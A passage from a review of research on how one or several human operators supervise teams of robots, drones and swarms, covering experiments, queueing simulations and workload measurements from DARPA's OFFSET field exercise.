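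Under hand control, 70% of the people who played video games daily or weekly trapped the truck, compared with 43% of the others. Eleven of the twelve men in the munitions study had played video games, so its hand-control results may be somewhat better than a broader group would achieve.

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) studied one operator with four simulated aircraft that had to strike targets at set times. The highest level of automation gave the best results on several measures, but operators using it hit friendly targets more often. The munitions study could not have shown this effect because its participants were almost never wrong about a target. When software times the attack well, the operator has less reason to look closely at each target before authorising it, and in a simultaneous attack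 he authorises all of them before he sees any results.

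## Experiments with vehicles that coordinate themselves

In the munitions experiment, software took over the timing of an attack, but the operator still chose every target. Other researchers have automated more of the coordination. In their experiments, the vehicles decide among themselves which of them goes where, and the operator intervenes occasionally, approves a plan, or commands the group as a whole. This should save the operator time, since nobody has to coordinate the vehicles by hand. However, the operator may understand less of what the vehicles are doing, and so intervene badly or too late.

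### Three robots that divide up a search

Under mixed-initiative control, vehicles act and coordinate by themselves, but the operator may step in at any time. In *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR* (urban search and rescue), Wang and Lewis (2007) compared this mode with manual control and with no operator. Fourteen people who had never controlled a robot each used three identical simulated robots, equipped with cameras and laser scanners, to search two damaged buildings. In each building, they had 20 minutes to find 14 victims and mark them on a map. They used mixed-initiative control in one building and manual control in the other.

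Under manual control, a robot went where the operator sent it and then stopped. Under mixed initiative, each robot headed for the nearest edge of the explored area that no other robot was planning to visit. The robots shared these plans through proxies, programs that negotiate for each team member. The operator could take over any robot by setting waypoints, steering it or turning its camera, and the robot went back to exploring afterwards.

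In the condition without an operator, the robots explored each building alone 16 times. They could not recognise victims, so Wang and Lewis counted a victim as found if it stayed on camera for at least two seconds and filled at least a ninth of the thumbnail.

| Comparison | Ground explored | Victims found |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed initiative against manual | More with mixed initiative (p < 0.004) | Marginally more with mixed initiative (p = 0.088) |
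| Mixed initiative against no operator | No difference (p = 0.58) | More with mixed initiative (p < 0.001) |
| Manual against no operator | Less with manual control (p < 0.001) | More with manual control (p < 0.001) |

Operators did not increase the area the robots covered, but they found more victims in it. They found a median of 7 victims in one building and 8 in the other, compared with 5 for the robots alone. The two-second rule may explain some of that gap, since a person can recognise a victim from a briefer or smaller glimpse. But the rule did not favour people in every respect, because a person can miss a victim on one camera while watching another.

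Wang, Lewis and Scerri (2006) had already reported this experiment in *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*. The participants match in number, age, sex, education and gaming habits, and several results are identical. In the earlier report, participants found significantly more victims under mixed initiative (p = 0.044). That p-value is half the later one because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. The two reports are therefore one piece of evidence, which is stronger for ground explored than for victims found.

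The experiment also cannot show that coordination produced the gain. In the cooperative mode the robots planned their own paths and set off again without waiting for an order, and the manual robots did neither. Wang and colleagues said in 2006 that this prevented them from attributing the gain to coordination alone, but the 2007 account attributes it to cooperation between the robots. A further condition, in which robots planned their own paths without sharing their plans, would have separated the effect of coordination from that of independent planning. If those robots had done nearly as well, most of the gain would have come from the robots not standing idle.

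Operators gave about as many waypoint commands in total under mixed initiative as under manual control, but in shorter episodes, and they switched between robots more often (p = 0.027). Those who switched more often found more victims. Switching accounted for 54% of the variation in victims found under mixed initiative and 37% under manual control. Wang and Lewis had expected frequent switching to hurt performance, and suggest that it helped because a moving robot soon passes things that somebody needs to look at. Skill may explain part of the link, since people who said they could use the interface well also found more victims (p < 0.001).

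The result was also surprising because, in earlier experiments with small teams of independent robots, giving the robots more autonomy had lowered both workload and performance. Wang and Lewis think the type of task explains the difference. The earlier experiments involved only navigation, which either the robot or the person must do at any given moment. A search also involves looking, so the robots can drive while the person watches the video.

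### Which part of a search to hand over

*Choosing Autonomy Modes for Multirobot Search* (Lewis, Wang and colleagues, 2010) tested whether driving the robots or looking for victims limits how many robots one person can run in a search. The experiment used teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. Some people did the whole job, others only explored, and others only looked for victims. People who did the whole job could not manage 12 robots and found half as many victims as those who only looked, but they explored about as much ground as those who only explored.

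Lewis and colleagues conclude that navigation is the limiting part of the job and the best candidate for automation. The data could also mean that people doing the whole job kept up their exploring at the expense of watching the video. Either way, automating navigation would free time for the video. The design closely matches the 2009 search by Lee and colleagues, and the two papers may describe the same sessions. The robots in the 2010 study worked independently, so it shows how much time driving takes but not coordination.

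Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, used a much larger team of 200 simulated searchers looking for five people lost in the wilderness. Each missing person had left ten belongings nearby, and several hundred irrelevant objects were scattered over the map. The supervisor judged whether each object the searchers found belonged to a missing person. Searchers could sweep a wide area coarsely or search a small one closely, and Hardin and Goodrich varied who chose. Under adaptive autonomy the searchers decided, under adjustable autonomy the supervisor did, and under mixed initiative either could.

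In an initial experiment with 12 participants, the three modes did not differ in the number of missing people found. In a second experiment with 18 participants, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers and halved their chance of noticing things, so that good judgement about where to look mattered more. This time the number found differed between modes.

| | Searchers decide | Supervisor decides | Either decides |
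|---|---|---|---|
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time searchers spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Average time to judge an object (simulation steps) | 163 | 923 | 550 |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Most, tied | Most, tied |

Searchers that decided for themselves covered the most ground, but 88% of the objects they found were irrelevant. Supervisors concentrated the search around real clues, but when they had sole control they could not keep up, and nearly a fifth of the searchers' time was wasted. Mixed initiative avoided that waste and kept most of the supervisor's judgement. It had the highest estimated probability of finding a missing person (about 57%), although it found no more people than the supervisor-only mode.

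Supervisors also often sent searchers a long way to a promising spot when uncommitted ones were closer, because they did not account for travel time. Software is good at matching searchers to places by distance. Hardin and Goodrich propose three conditions for mixed initiative to work in large teams: the person and the machines have complementary abilities, the machines can make progress without waiting for a person, and the person can direct many machines quickly. Vehicles in close formation often fail the second condition.

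### Calling plays

*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes a method, based on a sports team's playbook, that lets a supervisor tell a team to do something specific without directing each vehicle. The supervisor and the machines share a model of the job, arranged from broad goals down to detailed steps. The supervisor can delegate at any level, by calling a whole play or by spelling out part of it, and the software works out the rest. The prototype planned missions for uncrewed aircraft.

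Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple delegation interface in three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, and reported the results in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*. Participants ran up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. Depending on the condition, they could call plays, set waypoints by hand, or do both.

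- In one experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. The interface with plays raised the share of missions that succeeded and shortened the time they took.
- In another, people did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, at the price of a slight rise in the workload they reported.
- The remaining experiment compared eight interfaces. They differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. The more flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but that advantage disappeared with eight.

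The gain from combining plays with waypoints suggests that manual control recovers some of the flexibility that ready-made manoeuvres give up. However, manual control takes time, and so does deciding whether to use it. For example, if each robot needs 6 seconds of attention a minute and choosing how to command it takes 2 more, an operator with four robots is busy for 32 seconds of every minute. With eight robots, the commands take 48 seconds and the choices take 16, for a total of 64 seconds, which is more than the operator has.

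Flexibility may have stopped helping at eight robots because shifting between robots and between levels of automation hurt performance. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman found such an effect in the same game with four, six and eight robots, according to Wang and Lewis. Another possible reason is that the opposing team also doubled from four to eight, which made the game harder. The experiment cannot separate the effect of controlling more robots from the effect of facing more opponents.

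### Plans that the operator cannot follow

With plays, the operator starts the manoeuvre and so knows roughly what the team is trying to do. When software also forms the plans, the operator can lose that knowledge. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues studied a person supervising a team of cooperating agents that fought simulated fires. According to Wang and Lewis, human intervention made the system perform worse. Operators apparently could not follow the plans, which were complex and involved interdependent activities and resources.

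A plan for a single fire, like the example Wang and colleagues give, may include checking for civilians, shutting off gas and electricity, and spraying water. Rules set the order of these jobs and specify which can go ahead only while another is under way. Suppose a supervisor sees a crew standing near a large fire and sends it to spray water elsewhere. If that crew was waiting to shut off the gas, nobody can now safely spray the large fire. The supervisor would have needed to know the plan to see that the crew was not idle.

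In the victim search, by contrast, the robots only had to choose different places to explore. An operator who diverted one robot barely affected the others, and the diverted robot chose a new place afterwards. The two experiments are therefore more consistent than they seem. Intervention disrupts little where vehicles depend on one another weakly, but it can do much more harm where one vehicle's job enables another's. The fire-fighting result is also another exception to the assumption behind neglect time that attention always helps. Neglect benevolence in swarms depends on when a command arrives, whereas in the fire-fighting experiment the command itself was wrong.

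Designers can limit the damage by letting the operator accept or reject a plan without rewriting it. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied this arrangement with a mixed team of vehicles that searched for, tracked and struck targets. The vehicles allocated tasks and planned routes through a decentralised network rather than a central computer. The operator supervised the schedule, and the software prompted them at one of three rates to consider a new one.

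Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and lowered the whole system's performance. Performance also fell when the software's timing for a new plan didn't match the operators' judgment. Operators who ignored the software's prompts and demanded new schedules at a faster pace added to their own workload and kept the network from working at full capacity.

Approval therefore brings back some of the work that automatic coordination removes. If an operator needs 15 seconds to check a schedule, a new one every two minutes takes an eighth of their time, and a new one every 30 seconds takes half. A small improvement in the plan may not justify that time. Cooperating vehicles require the most checking, because a change for one vehicle can alter the schedules of several others, and the operator has to check them all. Participants in the munitions experiment authorised an attack only once, so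 they did not have to check repeated schedule changes.

### When one vehicle in a formation gets stuck

Tightly cooperating vehicles that coordinate themselves still break down, and when one stops, the rest have to wait for the operator. In *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach tried two remedies on real robots, Sony's small four-legged AIBO. One helped the operator see that coordination was failing, and the other gave the waiting robots work to do.

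Three robots moved in a triangular formation. The operator drove the leader, and the two followers used their own sensors to keep a set distance and angle from it. Operators could not see the robots directly and had to work out from the cameras alone whether a follower was dropping behind. Kaminka and Elmaliach added a display that showed only how the robots stood in relation to one another. It had one coloured dot per robot, and the dots formed the right shape when the robots did.

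Kaminka and Elmaliach counted how often followers lost track of the leader. They used results from eight of the nine novices, leaving out the ninth because his failure rate was about ten times that of the others. Interfaces with the display did better than cameras alone, both on an open course and on one with an obstacle. The best combination was the display plus all three cameras on the open course, and the display plus only the leader's camera on the obstacle course. The researchers think the extra video distracted people who were already steering with care. Seven other people used two robots to push a light bar, controlling the speed of one while the other pushed by itself. They kept the robots more nearly level when they had the display.

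The progress display in the RoboLeader experiment helped little, but operators there also had a map. The AIBO operators had neither a map nor a view from above.

To test the other remedy, Kaminka and Elmaliach disabled one follower so that it could not move or communicate, and eight operators had to find it. The usual method would be to stop the two working robots and drive them one at a time until the missing one came into view. In what Kaminka and Elmaliach call distributed control, the operator drove one working robot while the other searched by itself. The robot searching by itself started where the missing one would have been if it had only fallen behind, then spiralled outwards. They also tried leaving the whole search to the robots.

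Robots under distributed control found the missing robot sooner than robots driven by hand in two of the three hiding places, and slightly later in the one that was hardest to predict. They also found it sooner than robots searching alone in two of the three places. The researchers' expectations were partly wrong, since the robots alone needed 32 seconds for the place meant to be easy and under 23 seconds for the one meant to be of medium difficulty. The researchers report averages for the eight operators without statistical tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

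The gain comes from shortening the time that a whole formation waits for one vehicle. Teammates can start helping to resolve that vehicle's problem before the operator turns to it. The AIBO experiment, however, ended when a robot reached the missing one. It did not include repairing the missing robot or getting the formation moving again, which may well take an operator longer than the search.

### Commanding a swarm by group or by place

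In a swarm, the operator no longer deals with individual vehicles. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of commanding a swarm, with 32 participants and between 50 and 200 simulated robots. With selection control, the operator draws a rectangle around some robots and gives them a behaviour, such as "stop", "come here", "spread out" or "move at random", which stays with them wherever they go. With beacon control, the operator ties the behaviour to a place by putting a marker on the map, and any robot that comes within the marker's range takes on that behaviour.

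The robots had to find sources of information that appeared at random, about one every four seconds, and stay near each one to collect points from it. A source lost value while no robot attended to it. The robots could communicate only with near neighbours, so they also had to keep an unbroken chain of radio links back to a base station. After 25 minutes of training, each person did seven five-minute missions on maps that ranged from open ground to a cluttered building whose layout they did not know.

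The researchers also ran five programs that needed no operator. In the simplest, the robots moved at random throughout, as they would have if an operator had given no commands. The table gives the average share of available points that each method collected with 100 robots.

| Map | Selection | Beacons | Random movement, no commands | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49% | 38% | 64% | 75% |
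| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 53% |
| Scattered obstacles | 36% | 31% | 34% | 60% |
| Walls and corridors | 35% | 30% | 29% | 42% |
| Obstacles and walls, layout unknown | 37% | 34% | 35% | 61% |

On open ground, people did considerably worse than if they had left the robots to move randomly, because random movement spread the robots quickly and commands interrupted it. Obstacles reduced the performance of the randomly moving robots much more than that of the robots people controlled, so the gap closed, and people using selection did slightly better than random movement on the last three maps. People never came close to matching the best program, which pushed the robots away from one another and drew them towards any source they sensed.

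Sycara and Lewis summarise the experiment as showing that, as the surroundings grew more complex, selection became superior to a program in which robots moved at random but stopped to collect from any source they noticed. On the maps with obstacles, selection led the program by 719 points to 695, but it led on only two of the four when scores were measured as a share of the points that actually appeared. Kolling and colleagues found no significant difference between people and the program on the last three maps.

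The researchers deliberately made the comparison somewhat unfair to the operators. They wrote the programs for this task but gave people only general behaviours, to imitate a mission that designers had not foreseen. An operator would have needed about 225 actions per mission to reproduce the stopping behaviour with beacons, but people gave an average of 39 instructions. Practice also mattered, as a person who had helped to build the interface collected 72% of the points on the open map with selection, close to the best program's result. Operators would also have more to contribute in a search where only a person can recognise the targets, as they did with the three robots.

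People scored higher overall with selection than with beacons, by 779 points to 627 with 100 robots. A selection command changed the behaviour of 10 robots on average, and a beacon changed that of 30, including some that wandered into range. People whose beacons each affected more robots tended to score lower. Many of the changes in behaviour probably interrupted robots that were already doing something useful.

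Larger swarms were harder to use well with either method. When Kolling and colleagues added robots, they weakened each robot's sensors and radio to keep the swarm's total ability about the same. The scores of the program that stopped at sources did not differ significantly with swarm size (p = 0.55). People's scores fell by about 0.8 points per added robot with selection and about 1.5 with beacons. From 50 to 200 robots, the fitted lines drop by 18% for selection and 32% for beacons.

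People gave about the same number of commands at every swarm size, so each command affected more robots and became less precise as the swarm grew. In terms of command complexity, this is constant effort, O(1), but the results did not stay constant. When people used selection, those who gave more commands tended to score higher, most strongly with 200 robots (a correlation of 0.79). A designer who counted only commands would wrongly conclude that one person can run a swarm of any size.

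Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) saw potential for beacons in larger swarms in an earlier account of the same work, *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*, but the fuller analysis a year later suggested the opposite. The researchers still suspect that operators mainly need more training with beacons, since a badly placed one keeps doing harm until someone removes it.

### When the size of the swarm changes

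Experiments usually keep the number of vehicles fixed during a session. In practice, the number changes as vehicles fail, run low on power or join from another mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, asked whether an operator's workload depends only on the current number of vehicles or also on the number just before it changed.

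Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of drones flying in a flock. Each drone was one of four colours, and partway through each clip one drone vanished. Participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. In one study, 16 people saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones, and the flock size changed by at most two from clip to clip. In another, 18 people saw flocks of 8 to 24, and the size changed by up to 16. The researchers compared each rating with ratings of the same flock size when it had not changed from the previous clip.

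People rated their workload the same as or lower than in that baseline after small increases, and the same or higher after small decreases. Twelve drones felt somewhat easier to people who had just watched ten than to people who had just watched fourteen. The effect held for changes of two drones and, less firmly, for changes of four, while accuracy hardly changed. When the flock grew or shrank by eight or more, the difference in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

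Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental reset after a large change, and suggest that designers add vehicles gradually and remove them in large steps. The evidence for the reset is mixed. The researchers had predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from the baseline. Ratings moved back towards it instead, yet they count the prediction as supported. Participants did describe large increases as stressful and surprising. The small-change effect could also occur because people adjust their last rating too little, although that should produce larger gaps after larger changes. The groups were small, and the published comparisons use averages and standard errors, with no significance tests.

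Participants only watched, but Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. When a team that coordinates itself loses a vehicle, the others also redistribute its work, so the operator has to understand a new plan as well as watch a different number of vehicles.

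## Simulations of mixed teams and of several operators

Most of the experiments described so far put one person in charge of identical vehicles, but missions may combine aircraft, boats and ground robots and need more vehicles than one person can run. Nobody could test every combination of vehicles, jobs and operators with people, so researchers simulate the operator too.

Studies of mixed teams and of several operators mostly use discrete event simulation. Each vehicle produces requests at random intervals, such as a picture to check or a route to change. The requests wait in a queue, and the simulated operator handles them one at a time, spending a randomly drawn amount of time on each. Researchers run the mission many times and record how long the vehicles waited and how much of the time the operator was busy.

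### What changes when vehicles differ

Replacing one vehicle in a team with a different type can change how much of the operator's attention the team needs, because the new vehicle may need it more often or for longer. It can also make the vehicles depend on one another, if the new one has abilities that the others lack. The mapping robots and camera robots in the victim search depended on one another for this reason.

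Most simulations represent only the differences in attention, and some leave out even those. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built a model from observations of people under one set of conditions. In a study with 64 participants, the model predicted reasonably well how changes to the interface and to the vehicles' autonomy would affect results. But it covers only independent vehicles with the same abilities.

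Nehme's *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2009) criticised earlier models for representing differences between vehicles only as different neglect and interaction times. His main complaint was that they left out how operators choose which vehicle to attend to next. He also noted that the original concept of neglect doesn't account for a vehicle's partners, and that a model without cooperation could overestimate or underestimate the operator's load.

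### How busy a mixed team keeps one operator

In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated one operator with four different teams of three vehicles. The uniform team had three aircraft taking pictures of the surface. In the mixed teams, a boat, a communications relay aircraft, or both replaced original aircraft. Each interaction took 10 seconds on average. The percentages in the table are the sums of each vehicle's share of the operator's time, calculated as in fan-out.

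| Team | Neglect times | Share of the operator's time needed | Result compared with the uniform team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three imaging aircraft | 60, 60, 60 s | 43% | |
| Two imaging aircraft and a boat | 60, 60, 30 s | 54% | Busier operator, worse performance |
| Two imaging aircraft and a relay | 60, 60, 120 s | 36% | Less busy operator, equal or better performance |
| One of each | 60, 30, 120 s | 47% | Busier operator, worse performance |

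The simulated operator was deliberately imperfect and took longer to interact with a vehicle when switching to one of a different type or with a different job. The operator also returned to vehicles late. The delay, as a fraction of the neglect time, was the square of the difference between the share of time the operator was busy and 0.5. For an operator who is busy 90% of the time, the difference is 0.4 and the delay is 0.16 of the neglect time, or about 10 seconds if the neglect time is 60 seconds. Nehme and Cummings assumed the same delay for an operator who is busy only 10% of the time, reasoning that bored people also miss things.

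They also varied how soon the operator planned to return to each vehicle, using the full neglect time, three-quarters of it, or half of it. The team with the relay did no better than the uniform team when the operator waited the full time, apparently because switching between unlike jobs used up the time the relay saved. It did better when the operator came back early, because such an operator is busier and the time saved matters more.

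Nehme and Cummings conclude that the average neglect time decides whether a mixed team does better or worse than a uniform one. They treat the team with one of each vehicle as an exception because they took its average to be 60 seconds, the same as the uniform team's, and they attribute its poorer result to switching between vehicles. But 30, 60 and 120 average 70, so by their rule this team should have been easier to run. The table shows that the boat adds more work than the relay removes, so the team needs 47% of the operator's time before any switching, compared with 43% for the uniform team. Adding up the shares of time is therefore a better guide than averaging the neglect times.

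Nehme and Cummings partly assumed the link between busyness and performance. They subtracted the same penalty from each vehicle's score when the operator was too busy or too idle, so 90% busyness lowered each score by 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1, whatever else happened. Their results are more informative about which mixtures keep an operator busy than about how much performance suffers.

Serving the most important vehicle first, instead of the one that had waited longest, was expected to improve the operator's performance. It made no significant difference, probably because a request in a team of three never has more than two others ahead of it.

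None of the simulated vehicles depended on another, which is unrealistic for a communications relay because the other aircraft may need it to send their pictures. In the simulation, neglecting the relay lowered only its own score, and it had the lowest priority. If the operator instead had to spend 10 seconds adjusting the relay each time one of the two imaging aircraft moved to a new area, which each does every 70 seconds, the relay would need 20 seconds in every 70 instead of 10 in every 130. The whole team would then need 57% of the operator's time, and the mixture that looked easiest would be the hardest of the four.

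### Checking the simulated operator against people

The 2007 report contains no data from people. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues (2008) validated a later version of the model with an experiment, then predicted how operators would perform with other mixed teams. For his thesis, Nehme collected more data with an online game in which people supervised vehicles of different types. He used the model to recommend design changes, implemented some of them, and confirmed the predicted benefit in further experiments. This is a strong test because he made the predictions before running those experiments. In the model, vehicles also wait longer when the time needed to serve them varies by more than about 40%.

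Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested the assumption that vehicles wait longer for attention when operators are very busy, and found that it held for 74 people running a mixed team. With the measured relationship included, the simulation reproduced the data more accurately and made better predictions for other teams.

Nehme did let some requests depend on others. A vehicle cannot request help with a second picture until the operator has dealt with the first, and finishing at one target can trigger a request for the next. He explains both rules with a single vehicle, but the same mechanism could let an aircraft's discovery trigger a request from a boat, which would be enough to represent the pipeline inspection. It would not represent box pushing, where the robots affect each other continuously, and Nehme's model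 excludes continuous control.

### When cooperating vehicles belong to different people

When an aircraft and a boat have different operators, the operators have to coordinate too. Cummings and Mekdeci (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, asked whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. McDonald (2010), in *A Discrete Event Simulation Model For Unstructured Supervisory Control Of Unmanned Vehicles*, describes their experiment. Each team had three people, who each ran three vehicles. The team had to identify each target as friendly or hostile, then send a second vehicle with aid or weapons. In some teams each person had three vehicles of one type, so the job passed from one person to another. In others each person had one vehicle of each type. Targets appeared either every 30 seconds or in two bursts.

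The vehicles had complementary abilities, and one vehicle's job had to follow another's. Cummings and Mekdeci gave each simulated operator a separate queue and modeled talking to and checking on teammates as additional tasks. The model matched the measured results within a 95% confidence interval in all four conditions, though Cummings and Mekdeci wanted more data before trusting it to make predictions.

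This match does not show whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. Testing that would require a comparison with people working alone, and the experiment compared only teams of three. Also, the model's output was the time from a target's appearance to its completion, which can stay the same when effort rises. Suppose that identifying a target takes 20 seconds and delivering aid takes another 20. One person doing both works for 40 seconds. If two people share the job and each spends 5 seconds passing on or receiving the location, they work for a total of 50 seconds, a quarter more. With a target every 30 seconds, three people have 90 seconds of working time per target, so the extra 10 seconds may not cause any delay. In a burst of targets, the person with the surveillance vehicles would fall behind while the others waited, so dividing the work this way would lengthen completion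 times.

Wang and colleagues cite this simulation as evidence that difficulty rises steeply when several operators have to control interacting robots. But the experiment used a fixed number of people and vehicles, so, like the box-pushing one, it cannot show how fast the difficulty grows.

The model also assumes that operators notice every target as soon as it appears, which is unrealistic in a search. McDonald instead gave operators a probability of noticing each target. When a victim comes into a robot's camera view, the operator either misses it or notices it, and an operator who notices it may steer the robot for a better look before marking the place. He tested this version on data from a University of Pittsburgh experiment that compared two ways of dividing robots between operators.

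### Sharing the robots or dividing them

In queueing models, requests wait less when operators share a queue. Suppose that two operators each receive a request every 50 seconds on average, and that each request takes about 30 seconds. Under the standard assumptions of random arrivals and service times, a request waits an average of 45 seconds if each operator has a separate queue. If both serve a single queue, it waits about 17 seconds, because neither operator sits idle while the other has a backlog. But operators who share a queue must agree on who does what. If that adds 7 seconds to the time each request takes, the average wait returns to 45 seconds.

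In the Pittsburgh experiment, 60 pairs of students searched a simulated office building for victims with 24 identical robots. Half of the pairs shared all the robots, and in the other half each student controlled 12. Some pairs set waypoints, and others had robots that planned their own routes. According to McDonald, sharing made no significant difference to the number of victims found, but automatic route planning increased it (p = 0.001). Lee, Chien and colleagues also reported that pairs who shared robots found no more victims, but they may have used some of the same sessions.

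Wang and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 pairs who shared had simply divided the robots between themselves.

| How the pair worked | Robots planned their own routes | Operators set waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Both controlled all the robots | 8 | 3 |
| Divided the robots | 3 | 9 |
| Mixed or changing | 4 | 3 |

Pairs who controlled all the robots jointly found more victims than pairs who divided the robots between them (p = 0.012) and marked the victims' positions more accurately, but also missed more of the victims who appeared on camera. Automated route planning could explain all of these differences, because pairs chose joint control mostly when the robots planned their own routes, and pairs with such robots differed in the same three ways from pairs who set waypoints. They found 15.9 victims on average, compared with 12.3. Even if the way of working had no effect, the pairs with joint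 control would have found about 1.7 more victims than the pairs who divided the robots. Better evidence comes from an analysis that took route planning into account, in which the way of working affected the number of victims found per square metre (p = 0.042). However, pairs chose their own way of working, so more capable pairs may have preferred joint control.

Sharing robots also caused confusion. Pairs who shared deleted nearly half of the marks they had placed, while pairs with their own robots deleted about 16%. Wang and colleagues had expected sharing to help when robots got stuck and needed freeing, but the robots that planned their own routes covered as much ground without help, so there was little of that work for two people to balance.

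The Pittsburgh robots depended on one another only weakly. Those that planned their own routes signaled to nearby robots where they were going, to avoid searching the same places. The results therefore apply to a joint search in which software handles most of the coordination, and may not hold where two people have to keep a formation together.

### Operators who back each other up

Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, studied how operators help each other when they share robots. They used the Pittsburgh simulator with 24 pairs of operators, and each pair supervised 24 robots that planned their own routes. In half of the pairs, each operator controlled 12 robots and saw only those robots' video. In the other half, both operators could see every robot's video and control any robot that their partner was not steering. Each pair did three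 25-minute sessions.

Sharing again made no significant difference to the number of victims that pairs found, missed or marked in the wrong place. Pairs who shared talked for an average of 178 seconds a session, compared with 53 for pairs who did not. They also rated their workload lower (p = 0.042), and most of that difference came from the partner who felt busier. The gap between the two partners' scores was wider when they shared. Gao and colleagues interpret these results as signs of backup, in which one person takes on some of the other's work or corrects the other's mistakes, but the wider gap would also appear if one partner did less. The workload test treated each person's three sessions as separate observations, counting 48 people as 144, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

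In Gao and colleagues' simulation, requests from shared robots wait in a single queue that both operators serve, while pairs whose members each have their own robots have two queues. Operators who share robots can also correct each other's misplaced marks, and are more likely to do so while they are talking, but talking takes time away from other work. Gao and colleagues estimated how often these things happen from the experiment and then compared the model's output with the same experiment. The two did not differ significantly, but a model should reproduce the data it was fitted to, and with 12 pairs in each group only a large mismatch would have been significant.

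According to the abstract, including backup significantly improved the model. But the paper compares the complete model with the experiment rather than comparing versions with and without backup, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Gao and colleagues then used the model to try out situations that the experiment had not included:

- When most of the victims appeared to one operator's robots, sharing let the other operator help. With divided robots, one operator was overloaded and the other could do nothing about it.
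- When one operator worked up to six times more slowly, that person was busy about three times as long as the partner if the robots were divided, and about one and a half times as long if they were shared. Missed victims also increased more slowly with sharing.
- When one operator sometimes ignored requests for a few seconds, sharing pushed the work onto the other. Dividing the robots then gave a more even split, unless the victims were very unevenly distributed.

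They conclude that backup is worth having only when work arrives unevenly, because otherwise the operators take on the burden of coordinating for little benefit. They also expect that burden to grow with the number of operators, but their model covers only pairs.

Gao and colleagues say that interdependence in their task "was not high". Each request concerned one victim in one robot's view, and either operator could handle it alone. Vehicles that cooperate tightly may need both operators at once, for example when two people each steer one end of a formation around an obstacle. If each operator is busy 60% of the time, independently of the other, at least one of them is free 64% of the time, but both are free only 16% of the time. Sharing a queue shortens the wait for a request that either operator can handle, but it helps much less with a manoeuvre that needs both.

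## Field exercises and systems in use

The largest numbers of vehicles directed by one person come from military exercises and demonstrations. When organisers report "one operator, 100 drones", the hundred may include drones waiting on the ground, simulated drones, and drones doing unrelated jobs. The operator count usually includes only the person at the controls, not everyone else who kept the drones working. Few of these events have produced measurements.

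### The workload of a swarm commander

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a group of contractors that built a complete system for directing small aircraft and ground robots in a town. DARPA tested the systems in six field exercises at Army urban training sites. Printed tags on walls and boxes stood for clues, civilians, explosives and enemies, and some tags could disable a vehicle by radio. In a typical mission, the swarm searched the outside of the buildings, used what it found to locate an important target, and then secured the target.

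At the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two swarm commanders for *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The commander on duty sat in an upstairs room with no view of the vehicles, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Before the mission, the team prepared a plan made up of tactics, such as watching a particular building. The commander started parts of the plan and added new tactics as information came in. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

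The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. Every five seconds, software combined these readings into a workload estimate on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

Over twelve shifts, the software produced 12,181 usable estimates, and 377 of them (3.1%) were in the overload range. The published figure is 3.2%, apparently because Adams and colleagues divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. The commander crossed the overload threshold in eight of the twelve shifts, but the spells were brief. On the day with the most overload, the longest lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds.

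The shifts differed a great deal, and the number of vehicles does not explain the differences:

| Shift | Commander measured | Real vehicles | Average workload | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, simulated vehicles only | First | 0 | 51.9 | 9.5% |
| 14 November | First | 93 | 43.1 | 0.5% |
| 16 November, important visitors watching | Second | 91 | 50.5 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00, high wind and network failures | Second | 81 | 50.3 | 6.1% |
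| 18 November, 13:30, two commanders sharing the work | First | 140 | 42.2 | 0% |

The shifts on 14 and 16 November used almost the same number of real vehicles, but the share of overload was about 14 times higher on the 16th. The two shifts had different commanders, and the second rated their stress at the maximum shortly before the visitors' shift began. The highest share came from a shift that rain had forced into a hotel conference room, where the team worked with simulated vehicles. On 17 November, network failures kept every vehicle on the ground early in the shift, yet the average workload was about the same as on the visitors' day.

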